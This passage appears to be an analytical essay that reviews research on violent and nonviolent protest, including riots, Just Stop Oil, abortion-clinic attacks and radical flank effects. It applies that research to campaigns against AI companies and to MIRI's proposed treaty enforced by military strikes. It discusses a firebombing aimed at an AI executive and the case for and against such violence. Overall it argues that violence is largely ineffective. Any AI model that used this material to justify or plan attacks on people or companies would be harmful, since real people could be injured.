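$$\text{effect of a riot} = \frac{\text{difference in vote change between dry and wet counties}}{\text{difference in their exposure to riots}}$$

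Suppose dry counties were 20 percentage points more likely than wet ones to be near a riot, and their vote moved 1.2 points further away from the Democrats. If rain affected the vote only through riots, the riots must account for the whole 1.2 points, and the Democrats lost 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6 points in each county near a riot. These inputs are invented, but the result is close to Wasow's own estimates of 5.6 and 7.9 points.

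He also checked whether rain at other times predicted the vote. Rain in early April, before King's death, did not, and neither did rain between 11 and 30 April, when only 5% of the riots took place. If wet counties had been more Democratic for some unrelated reason, rain on those days should have predicted the vote too.

Wasow simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April riots, using a cautious estimate that the riots had lowered the Democratic vote share by about two points in the counties exposed to them. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who had championed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations. If this is right, the riots probably helped to elect Nixon, who ran on law and order.

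News coverage is a likely reason that violent and nonviolent protests have different effects. Wasow collected 3,213 newspaper articles about a random sample of 500 protests. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about nonviolent protests, and "shot" was about three times as common in articles about violent ones. When police attacked peaceful marchers, reporters still wrote mostly about rights. When protesters were violent, reporters wrote about disorder, even if the police had held back. Civil rights leaders understood this and chose Birmingham and Selma partly because the police chiefs there had short tempers. One reporter called a peaceful picket that the police left alone "a dull story". The protesters who blockaded OpenAI had the same problem, since the police offered to let them use the sidewalk and then cut their chain.

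The study's margins of error may be too narrow, because neighbouring counties share the same weather and its thousands of counties therefore provide much less independent information than their number suggests. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because ordinary comparisons of the same April riots gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. Wasow could use rain only for the violent protests, so the finding that nonviolent protest helped the Democrats has weaker support than the finding that riots hurt them.

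Wasow notes that more than 750 protests turned violent in the period he studied, and that a smaller number might have had a different effect or none. The political scientist Ryan Enos writes in Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial tension was then near its twentieth-century peak and that the destruction was far greater than in recent riots. An attack on one executive resembles the events of 1968 even less than those riots do. Voters who saw cities burning could fear for their own neighborhoods, but hardly anyone expects a firebomb meant for the head of an AI company to hit their neighborhood.

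### Campaigns to bring down governments

The best-known comparison of violent and nonviolent movements is by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, according to R Street Institute's *When Protest Works and When It Backfires*. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns do better because they keep their legitimacy, because far more people are willing to join them, and because they can win over some opponents, including soldiers and officials.

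The study classified each campaign by its main method, and most of the violent ones were armed insurgencies. A campaign could include riots and still count as nonviolent, as the Iranian revolution did even though crowds burned banks and cinemas. The two success rates therefore compare mass movements with armed insurgencies, and they cannot show whether a mostly peaceful movement gains or loses when some of its members break windows.

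Violent and nonviolent campaigns may also have faced different opponents. People often take up arms because the government shoots peaceful protesters, and in those cases the violent campaigns had the harder task from the start. Researchers can adjust for how repressive a government was, but they cannot be sure they have accounted for everything that made a peaceful campaign look hopeless to the people involved.

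Success has become rarer since the original data ended. In a 2020 article, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 8% of violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns were still more successful, and by a larger ratio than before. Chenoweth's explanations for the decline in nonviolent success include smaller campaigns, too much reliance on street demonstrations at the expense of strikes, and governments that have learned to wear protesters down.

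None of these percentages apply to campaigns against AI companies. The campaigns in the data wanted to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. A campaign against a dictator succeeds once enough soldiers and officials stop obeying him. An AI company may also collapse if its staff leave, but that achieves little if they go to work for a rival. The campaigns were also far larger than the protests outside OpenAI, which have drawn a few dozen people. The 26% success rate for violent campaigns is not a lone attacker's chance of success, because those campaigns had organised fighters, often thousands of them.

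The advantage of nonviolence may not extend to everyone. In *Effective for Whom?* (2022), Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts found that across countries, nonviolence increased the chance of success only for campaigns by dominant ethnic groups. In their experiments in the United States and Israel, people judged the same peaceful protest to be more violent, and more in need of policing, when the protesters were an ethnic minority. This perception may reduce what minority groups gain by staying peaceful.

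This seriously qualifies the general claim that nonviolence works better. It shows only that peaceful methods may give minorities no advantage over violence, not that violence works for them. It is also hard to reconcile with Wasow's results, in which a Black minority gained from peaceful protest and lost from riots, although his evidence for the gain is weaker than his evidence for the loss. People who fear superintelligence are not an ethnic group, but they could face a milder form of the same prejudice. If newspapers and security departments come to treat every campaigner as a potential terrorist, sit-ins will win campaigners less sympathy.

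### Experiments on public support

Experiments can avoid some of the problems of historical data. Researchers typically show people a news article about a protest, which is violent in one version and peaceful in another, and ask how much they support the cause. Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021) combined 16 results of this general kind, 14 of them from experiments, covering 4,598 people in total.

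They reported the effects as *d*, which allows researchers to compare studies that used different questionnaires. It is the difference between the average answers of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose people rate their support from one to seven, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If one group averages 4.4 and the other 4.0, then *d* is 0.4 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.27.

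The experiments are good evidence that nonviolence increases support. Its combined effect was *d* = 0.25, which is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about nonviolence would be more supportive about 57% of the time. The experiments do not establish that violence reduces support. Its effect was *d* = −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so violence could have reduced support slightly, increased it slightly or made no difference.

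Dahlum, in *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, reports a larger experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. Participants supported nonviolent movements much more than violent ones, mainly because they thought nonviolence was morally better. Whether they expected it to work mattered less. Even a successful attack might therefore not win public support, because many people would object to the attack itself.

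All these experiments measure what people say soon after reading about a protest, which is often fictional. In real life, people hear about protests from friends and politicians who disagree about what happened, and most people soon forget them. A violent movement may also frighten people into keeping their criticism to themselves, and experimenters can't reproduce that fear with a news article. Winning public support is also only one way to change policy.

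Publication bias is another worry. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay accused scholars of being unwilling to publish evidence that violent protest works. Orazani and colleagues found a larger average effect in published studies (0.39) than in unpublished ones (0.22), which suggests that journals are more likely to publish striking results in favour of nonviolence. But the gap disappeared once they allowed for differences between the protests, such as whether the target was a government. The accusation is also too sweeping, because journals have published several studies in which violence seemed to work.

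### When governments give way to riots

Some of those studies concern the same American riots as Wasow's. Wasow cites research that found higher welfare spending after Black political violence under certain conditions, and other work that traces affirmative action partly to the sense of crisis the riots created. Enos and two colleagues found that the Los Angeles riot of 1992 mobilised some voters and increased support for spending on local schools. In more recent experiments, American citizens, civic groups and public officials disapproved of violent protests but also became more willing to change policy. The Civil Rights Act of 1968, which Congress passed a week after King's death, both banned discrimination in housing, as the movement wanted, and included an anti-riot measure that conservatives wanted.

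In *Violence, What is It Good for?*, Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2023) provide the broadest evidence that violence can win concessions. They argue that public support is the wrong test, because a government can ignore a popular movement and give way to an unpopular one. They counted how often each government gave way per year, using a database of protests by 50 or more people against governments in 138 countries from 1991 to 2018. A government gave way if it met the protesters' demands or agreed to discuss them at a formal meeting, without also arresting or beating anyone.

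Each additional violent protest in a year was associated with 5.3% more concessions. The average was only 0.35 concessions a year, so at that rate about 54 more violent protests would be associated with one more concession. The link was statistically significant only in fairly democratic countries, a group that includes the United States. Peaceful ways of increasing pressure seem to have had more effect. An additional protest that lasted more than one day was associated with 18.7% more concessions, and an additional nationwide protest with 16.5%. Violent protests can also be long or nationwide, but a protest does not need violence to be either.

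Violence also made repression much more likely. When Onursal and colleagues analysed protests one at a time, violence multiplied the odds that a government would repress a protest rather than ignore it by between 11 and 19. Violence clearly raised the odds of a concession only when the previous violent protest was three to six months earlier, and then by a factor of 1.8. They tested three such periods, and even if violence never led to concessions, there would be about a 14% chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck.

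Klein and Regan had used the same database and found that violence was ineffective. Onursal and colleagues think both findings are correct. They suggest that a government may refuse violent protesters and then make concessions to the next group because it fears more violence. This is plausible, and a campaigner might reasonably cite it.

A simpler explanation is that years with more protests have both more violence and more concessions. Suppose a fifth of all protests turn violent, and a government gives way to one protest in 20 whatever the protesters do. A year with 20 protests would then have four violent ones and one concession, while a year with 100 would have 20 violent ones and five concessions, even though violence had achieved nothing. The main analysis controls for the number of long protests and the number of nationwide ones, but not for the total number, so this could account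 for at least part of the result.

In a revised version of the article covering 119 countries, Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2024) again find that violence was associated with concessions. They put more weight on exhaustion, arguing that repeated waves of violent protest use up a government's resources and its will to hold out. This mechanism gives little reason to expect a lone attacker to succeed, and the database, which only includes protests of at least 50 people, would not record such an attack. The crowds were also threatening the government that could grant their demands, whereas someone who attacks an AI company puts pressure on its managers, who cannot pass a law against superintelligence.

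### Violence against abortion clinics

The American campaign of violence against abortion providers resembles an attack on an AI company more closely than a riot does. Small numbers of people attacked private organisations because they believed a lawful activity was killing on an enormous scale. They also had a clear aim, to end abortion, so their progress towards it can be measured.

*Aftershocks* (Jacobson and Royer, 2010) examined more than 300 serious attacks on abortion providers between 1973 and 2003. It compared abortion services in each affected county before and after the first attack, using other counties to estimate what would have happened without the attack. The number of providers per woman of childbearing age fell by 6–9%. The abortion rate fell by 8–9% and stayed lower for years. Someone who looked only at those counties would conclude that the violence had partly worked.

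But abortions increased in counties within 50 miles. The increase offset about two-thirds of the fall and, given the margin of error, could have offset all of it. Birth records provide a second check because they show where the mother lives, not where she would have sought an abortion. Births to women in the attacked counties rose by about 1% between seven and 11 months after an attack, then returned to normal. That came to about 5,700 extra births, compared with 46,000 to 70,000 fewer abortions in the same counties in the first year, so the great majority of the women affected had evidently gone elsewhere for an abortion.

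The comparison is valid only if the timing of the attacks was more or less random. Jacobson and Royer tested this in several ways. For instance, they checked whether local newspapers had been writing more about abortion before the attacks, and found that they had not. A bigger limitation is that the method cannot detect a nationwide effect. If an attack in one state frightened doctors in every state equally, the attacked counties would look no different from the rest. The number of providers per woman of childbearing age in the United States fell by more than 40% from its peak, and the study does not determine how much violence contributed.

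The attacks on abortion clinics killed people and made staff afraid to go to work, whatever their effect on the total number of abortions. In 2005, a quiet year, 23% of clinics said at least one employee had resigned because of violence, harassment or intimidation. According to Jacobson and Royer, the violence also led to a 1994 law that made it a federal crime to obstruct access to a clinic. Peaceful opponents of abortion who blocked entrances then faced federal charges, partly because of other people's violence.

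An attacker who cared only about one county might call an 8% fall in abortions a success, but subtracting the abortions that moved elsewhere leaves at most a third of that effect nationally, and perhaps none. Displacement is a bigger problem for someone who fears superintelligence, because their aim is global. Moving is probably also easier for AI. A woman who could not use her local clinic had to travel within a few weeks, while most customers of an AI company can switch to a competitor without travelling. Researchers and chips are scarcer than customers, and some of their work might be lost for good, but an observer who saw only that one laboratory had stopped operating could not tell how much.

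Lawful restrictions can fail in the same way if they are local. Jacobson and Royer cite research on state laws requiring parents to be involved in a minor's decision to have an abortion. These laws seemed to reduce abortions within a state by 15–25%, but births rose only slightly if at all, because women crossed state lines for abortions. A national government, however, can apply the same law everywhere in the country.

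### How confident should campaigners be?

The blogger Michael Dickens reviewed the research on protest in *Do Protests Work?* (2025) and concluded with 90% confidence that protests work in certain contexts. He discloses that he had donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests against AI development, and that he wanted to find that protests work.

Dickens gave little weight to studies that only showed opinion changing after a protest. He relied mainly on natural experiments, in which something outside anyone's control, usually the weather, affected where people protested. He found five, including Wasow's.

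| Protest | Estimated effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party rallies, 2009 | Republican vote share up 1.6 points | Margins of error may be slightly too narrow |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates up 2.5 points | Rain did not predict turnout, so the researchers combined several weather measures |
| First Earth Day, 1970 | More support for environmental spending, and fewer birth defects a decade later | The change in opinion was clear only among people who had been under 20 |
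| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points | Rain in other weeks also predicted the vote |
| Riots of April 1968 | Democratic share of the white vote down 5.6 points | One month of riots, after one assassination |

Dickens left out the Black Lives Matter study because if rain before the protests also predicted the election, something other than the protests may explain the result. The other three nonviolent protests had an average gain of about 1.6 points. He then assumed that each of those three studies had an equally precise unpublished counterpart that found no effect. This lowered the average to 0.8 points, which was barely statistically significant. Publication bias would therefore not have to be very strong to undermine the finding, although Dickens saw no sign of invented data and thinks the finding will probably hold up.

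When Dickens added the 1968 riots to the average, the overall effect of protest was no longer distinguishable from zero. The conclusion that protests work therefore depends on treating violent and nonviolent protest separately. Dickens thinks this is justified because a statistical test showed a clear difference between them and the laboratory experiments found a similar difference. But his comparison includes only one study of violent protest.

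The 90% also applies to a particular kind of protest. All five protests were large and nationwide, took place in the United States, and made demands that a good part of the public already supported. Dickens says it is unclear how well the results carry over to small protests or more radical demands, and Stop AI's blockade was both small and radical. A campaigner could use his review to defend a national march for AI regulation with some confidence, but it gives much weaker support for chaining a door or fasting outside an office.

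A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave an 80% chance that violence does not work and a 40% chance that it backfires. These estimates roughly match the evidence, since Wasow found that violence backfired and the experiments found no clear effect. If the 40% is part of the 80%, the estimates imply a 20% chance that violence helps, a 40% chance that it does nothing and a 40% chance that it makes things worse. Violence would then have to do twice as much good when it worked as harm when it backfired to break even, before counting the people it injured.

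## Disruptive climate protest and the radical flank effect

The radical flank effect is the increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderates caused by its radicals. Moderates may gain support by contrast, because a group that lobbies politicians looks reasonable beside one that smashes windows. They may also lose support by association, if people who dislike the window-smashing conclude that the whole movement is like that. If radical action usually increased support for moderates, a campaigner could defend an unpopular blockade, or even an attack, on those grounds.

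Herbert Haines introduced the idea of a radical flank effect in 1984 after studying donations to American civil rights organisations. He argued that the rise of more radical Black groups in the 1960s led white donors to give more to moderate ones. But it is hard to tell cause from effect in this kind of history. A group may turn to drastic tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention.

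### Experiments with invented groups

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning what people read. In their first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group that either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, threw animal blood over streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it from one to seven. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 among people who had read about the radical tactics and 5.01 among those who had read about the peaceful marches.

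The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about the climate. In the radical version, the radicals damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group averaged 73.2 out of 100 after this version and 69.3 after the peaceful one.

The effect is about *d* = 0.14 in both experiments, a little over half the effect of nonviolence in Orazani and colleagues' meta-analysis. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the radicals would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time. The radicals' tactics also reduced support for the radicals themselves, and in the animal rights experiment this loss was about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

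Radical demands did not have the same effect. Some participants read about a climate group that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and others about one that wanted to phase them out of cars and buildings over 15 years. The difference did not significantly change support for the moderates. These experiments provide little evidence for the common hope among campaigners that an extreme demand will make a modest one look sensible.

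Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a contrast between the two groups, because participants read about them in quick succession. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and a lobbying group in June may remember only that both were about the climate. The invented moderates also had no opponents trying to persuade the public that they and the radicals were the same people, as real moderates do, and such efforts could shrink the benefit to moderates or turn it into a loss.

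### The M25 blockades

Just Stop Oil, a British group founded in 2022, wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. For a week that November, its members blocked the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey the same people before and after. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), published in a scientific journal, reports the study.

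Among the 1,415 people who answered both surveys, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, and to identify with it more. Each extra point of awareness was associated with a rise of 0.09 points in support and 0.14 in identification, on seven-point scales. Both results were statistically significant.

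The average effect was very small. At that rate, the 0.21-point rise in awareness of Just Stop Oil would have added about 0.02 points to support for Friends of the Earth. Support rose by 0.06 points, so most of the increase probably had other causes. This estimate is rough, because the blockades could also have influenced people who already knew Just Stop Oil well.

One possible cause is COP27, a United Nations climate conference that took place at the same time. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both organisations. Social Change Lab replies that news of the conference should also have increased support for climate policies, whereas awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not for those policies. This reply is reasonable but inconclusive, since reading about environmental groups could make people like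 them more without changing their views on policy. The survey may also have sharpened the contrast between the two organisations by asking about them together.

A much more impressive figure from the study is that two million more people came to support the goals of Friends of the Earth. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* cites this figure as evidence of the radical flank effect. But the figure is the whole change between the two surveys, from 50.4% to 53.7% of the population, so it includes any effect of COP27. The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in showing that such protest works. It reasonably warns readers to be careful with experiments that find a backlash, but it also cites Wasow on how protest sets the political agenda without mentioning his finding that riots lost the Democrats votes.

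### Where the effect fails to appear

The largest of the later experiments found no benefit to moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a survey of 8,001 French people, some of whom read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. If the five groups, including a control group, were about equal in size, an effect of 0.14 would have been about four times the standard error, so the survey would very likely have detected it.

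*They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, may help explain the disagreement. In it, a radical wing increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed them. But the moderates in Simpson's research gained support without commenting on the radicals, so distancing cannot be the whole explanation.

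The effect may also be brief. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. It compared Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, with the more moderate Fridays for Future. In months with more coverage of Last Generation, news articles and comments at left-leaning outlets became more favourable to Fridays for Future, while comments at right-leaning outlets became less favourable. The gains did not last. People who comment on news articles are not very typical of the public, but the division between left and right resembles a weaker pattern in the M25 survey. In that survey, people who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less if they already disliked Friends of the Earth, and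 more if they liked it.

A review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found effects in both directions and concluded that harm to moderates "seems more likely" when radicals use violence. That fits poorly with Simpson's findings on stone-throwers, but those activists were fictional and had not received weeks of television coverage.

### Disliking the protesters and agreeing with them

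People who ask whether a protest "worked" often conflate public approval of the protesters, public support for their cause, and changes in government policy. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, measured the first two in a German experiment. They gave 1,698 people a news report about climate activists near the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the activists demonstrated in a park, and in another they blocked the street beside it. Approval of their actions fell from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale when they blocked the street, but support for their demands did not change. Feelings about other climate activists did not change either, so there was no flank effect in either direction.

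This makes sense, because a driver stopped by a blockade learns nothing about the climate from it, so he can think the protesters selfish and still want lower emissions. But the experiment may have understated the effects of a blockade. Among people who read about the park, 23% later said that the activists had blocked a street, so many participants evidently arrived with a picture of climate protest that one article could not change. The sample was also mostly male and left-leaning.

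Other experiments suggest that disruptive protest has more mixed effects on its cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that 511 British people thought worse of activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building, but became more concerned about climate change. The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) describes political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt's experiments with news articles about a Danish motorway blockade and an interrupted British snooker match. An American experiment, *Out of the labs and into the streets*, compared a legal march with civil disobedience over oil and gas drilling.

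| Protest in the experiment | View of the protesters | View of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Street blockade, Germany | Less approval of their actions | No change in support for their demands |
| Blockade and spray paint, Britain | Less support | More concern and more intention to act |
| Motorway blockade and snooker match | Not reported | More people named climate as a major issue, but fewer supported the specific demand |
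| Civil disobedience over drilling, United States | Less support | No change in support for the policy |
| Occupation, blockade and damage, France | Less support | Less support for climate policies |

The protesters nearly always become less popular, but the effect on their cause varies. In the Danish case, people who read about the blockade against new motorways became more likely to want them. Participants across Vandeweerdt's two cases were also 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change as a major issue. A protest can therefore draw attention to a problem while making the protesters' proposed solution less popular.

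Protest may harm a cause more when opinions about the cause are less settled. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. In five of them, extreme protest reduced support for the cause as well as for the movement. Jarren Nylund, who led the British experiment on spray paint, suggests that climate change is so widely recognised as urgent that people keep supporting action whatever they think of the activists. The French results are an exception.

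Just Stop Oil was also unpopular outside the laboratory, but public concern about the climate stayed high throughout its three-year campaign. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, found that only 16% of the British public viewed the group favourably, while 82% agreed that climate change was important. Opinion on new oil and gas licences moved in favour of drilling in the summer of 2023, mainly among Conservative voters, but had moved back by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift to the government's arguments about energy security. They doubt that Just Stop Oil caused it, partly because only 17 of 250 people surveyed could describe the group's demand accurately. People who didn't know the demand are also unlikely to have been persuaded by it.

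Effects on policy are the hardest to trace. The number of press articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a rise in coverage of Just Stop Oil. The group seems to have helped make licensing a political issue, but it did not control how politicians used the issue. A Conservative minister defending new licences called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Labour had promised in opposition to ban new licences and later did so in government, but nobody can say whether it would have banned them without the protests.

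*When Are Social Protests Effective?*, a review by Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues, concludes that peaceful protest is better at mobilising sympathisers, whereas disruption can produce policy change among people who resist the cause. This gives some support to unpopular tactics. But the review counts both public support for a proposed policy and the adoption of a policy as "policy change", so its conclusion does not show that disruption gets laws passed.

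### Prison, new laws and the end of Just Stop Oil

In July 2024 a court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison. Conservative ministers had cited the group to justify stricter laws against protest, and police statistics indicate that officers used those laws mainly against it. The laws also apply to campaigners who had nothing to do with Just Stop Oil. They had other causes besides the group's protests, since 63% of the public supported criminalising tactics such as roadblocks in February 2022, before the group became known.

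Just Stop Oil's unpopularity may have made the public more willing to accept harsh punishment of its activists. When Berglund and colleagues asked in 2023 about "non-violent but disruptive protest" without naming anyone, only 29% of respondents thought prison appropriate. In a 2024 survey about the sentences of Just Stop Oil activists, a majority approved of the harsh terms. The questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that being disliked can hurt protesters even if it doesn't hurt their cause.

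Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests because it had won a ban on new licences. The prison sentences are an obvious rival explanation, since a small group cannot easily replace people jailed for years, and others may be deterred. The protests may also have stopped publicising the group's demand. In April 2022, 19 of 27 Guardian articles mentioning the group stated its demand clearly, compared with two of 34 in June 2023.

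Labour won the general election in the same month that the long sentences were imposed, so the timing does not help to decide between victory and punishment as explanations. All three explanations could be true. The group's own account is weak evidence, because campaigners would rather announce a victory than admit that they were frightened or tired.

### What carries over to AI

No published experiment appears to have tested how people react to protests against AI companies. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but their experiment concerned people's knowledge of AI and their expectations of its economic effects. They note that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue. That could reduce the risk of protests driving left and right apart, as coverage of Last Generation seems to have done in Germany. But it could also mean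 that fewer people have settled opinions, so dislike of the protesters spreads more easily to their cause.

Public concern about AI is already high, so protesters have fewer people left to alarm. They might still persuade people to treat the danger as a priority, much as Vandeweerdt's articles did for climate change. But the Danish result suggests they could succeed at this even as support for a specific proposal, such as a pause in development, falls.

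Because only a few companies build the most advanced models, protesters can obstruct them without stopping thousands of commuters. Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI's doors inconvenienced almost nobody. Social Change Lab suspects that Just Stop Oil's earlier protests at oil depots avoided a backlash partly because they caused the public less trouble. But Nylund and his colleagues found that people judged activists about as harshly for protesting at a fossil fuel company's headquarters as for protesting at shops. Targeting AI companies directly may therefore win protesters less goodwill than they expect.

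The contrast effect is even less likely to carry over, because it depends on the audience being able to tell moderates from radicals. Most British people had heard of Just Stop Oil, and about half already supported Friends of the Earth. Groups that campaign on AI are small and much less familiar, and people could easily confuse PauseAI, which avoids civil disobedience, with Stop AI. Critics encouraged this confusion after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home by blaming "AI doomers" in general. The Austrian experiment suggests that moderates are right to condemn such attacks publicly, though this can only help with people who hear the condemnation.

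Moderates in Simpson's experiments gained support when the radicals threw stones or advocated violence, and a defender of violence could cite that result. But the gains were about four points out of 100, support for climate policy did not rise, and none of the fictional radicals tried to kill anyone. The M25 survey found a similar benefit from a nonviolent blockade, so even someone who trusts the radical flank effect has no reason to think it requires violence.

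## Force by states: strikes on nuclear programmes and a proposed AI treaty

Some people who condemn violence against AI companies want governments to ban superintelligence and to enforce the ban by military force if everything else fails. These positions are consistent if a government's threat would lower the risk and a private attack would not. No state appears to have bombed another's data centre to prevent superintelligence, so the nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. People who defended those attacks also argued that waiting would be worse.

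### The proposed ban

In his 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky called for a ban on training AI systems with more than a set amount of computing power, with no exceptions for governments or armies. The limit would fall as training methods improved. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira reads out the passage on enforcement, in which Yudkowsky asks states to fear a "shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the ban.

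Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Training runs that use more than 10^22 arithmetic operations would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10^24 would be banned. By 2025, about 30 models had already used more than ten times that limit, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). People could keep using existing models.

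The treaty would work mainly by controlling chips. Members would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council that decides unanimously. The drafters estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want to enforce the ban even against countries that never signed the treaty.

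Under the proposed treaty, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions". These should normally begin with trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the member could use cyberattacks, seize chips or take military action. It would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the threat had gone. It could not use the treaty as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. A country that left the treaty would first have to give up its advanced chips, and would still be subject to protective actions afterwards.

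In his debate with Shapira, John Alioto objected that the TIME article made no exception for allies or nuclear powers, so the policy would apply even to a data centre under the Kremlin. Shapira answered that every strictly enforced treaty depends on a threat of this kind. That answer works for a member that violates the treaty, but less well for a country that never agreed to the ban, because treaties ordinarily bind only the states that join them.

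The drafters rely here on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in the usual sense, so lawyers would dispute whether a strike on a state outside the treaty was legal. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that its writers are not well versed in international law.

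### Lawful force and private violence

Yudkowsky treats state force differently from a firebombing because people can foresee and avoid lawful force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he hopes that Sam Altman will have to fear only the force of his country, state, county and city, as before, with one more rule to obey. Even an unjust law can meet this standard, since a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of his harvest at least knows how to stay safe. But Yudkowsky is describing a state that works well, and he admits that not every country has one.

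A coalition of governments can state its terms, check that a country has met them and withdraw the threat. A private attacker cannot offer this kind of safety. Even if OpenAI gave one attacker everything he asked for, it would have no assurance against the next, who might want something else.

However, the draft treaty only partly meets Yudkowsky's standard. To avoid attack, a country would have to avoid both building superintelligence and appearing to build it. Each member could judge the evidence for itself, and the Executive Council would review an action only afterwards. This recreates the unilateralist's curse among governments. If ten members had the means to strike, and each independently had a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless data centre for a threat, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them made that mistake.

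Requiring the council's approval beforehand would reduce this danger, but it would let either the United States or China veto any strike, and they might not agree in time. Since the council decides unanimously, either country could apparently also block a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

States sometimes use force because of false information, as when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of incorrect intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that states also exempt themselves from their own rules, which makes their violence capricious. No court could force the United States or China to obey the proposed treaty. Even so, public rules would make an unjustified strike easier to recognise and condemn. MIRI expects that, without a treaty, governments frightened of superintelligence might attack one another,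 and it presents the draft as a way to avoid that.

### Israel's strike on Osirak

In 1981 France was building Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. After failing to persuade France and the United States to halt construction, Israel destroyed the reactor in an air raid on 7 June. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. Israel claimed that it had set Iraq back at least a decade, and Bill Clinton later called the raid "a really good thing".

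Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and judged the raid less favourably. Before the raid, Iraq's pursuit of a weapon had been "directionless and disorganized". Afterwards, Saddam Hussein secretly set up a nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. Losing the reactor forced his scientists to enrich uranium, a slower and more difficult route, but despite gross inefficiency Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb a decade later.

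*The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (RealClearWorld, 2012) cites the political scientist Dan Reiter's figures, by which Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after the raid. The raid may not explain all of this growth. Iraq was at war with Iran, whose aircraft had attacked the same nuclear centre in 1980, and Saddam had other reasons to want a bomb.

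It is also unclear how much of a threat the raid removed. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the 'Success' at Osiraq* that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a weapon. Iraq would have had to hide the work from inspectors, and France had promised to shut the reactor down if it detected any such work.

*The Begin Doctrine*, an analysis from the Israeli security institute INSS, defends the raid. It argues that Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria delayed both countries' nuclear programmes for much longer than the technical damage alone would have. It also states that the attacks caused no casualties, but 11 people died at Osirak.

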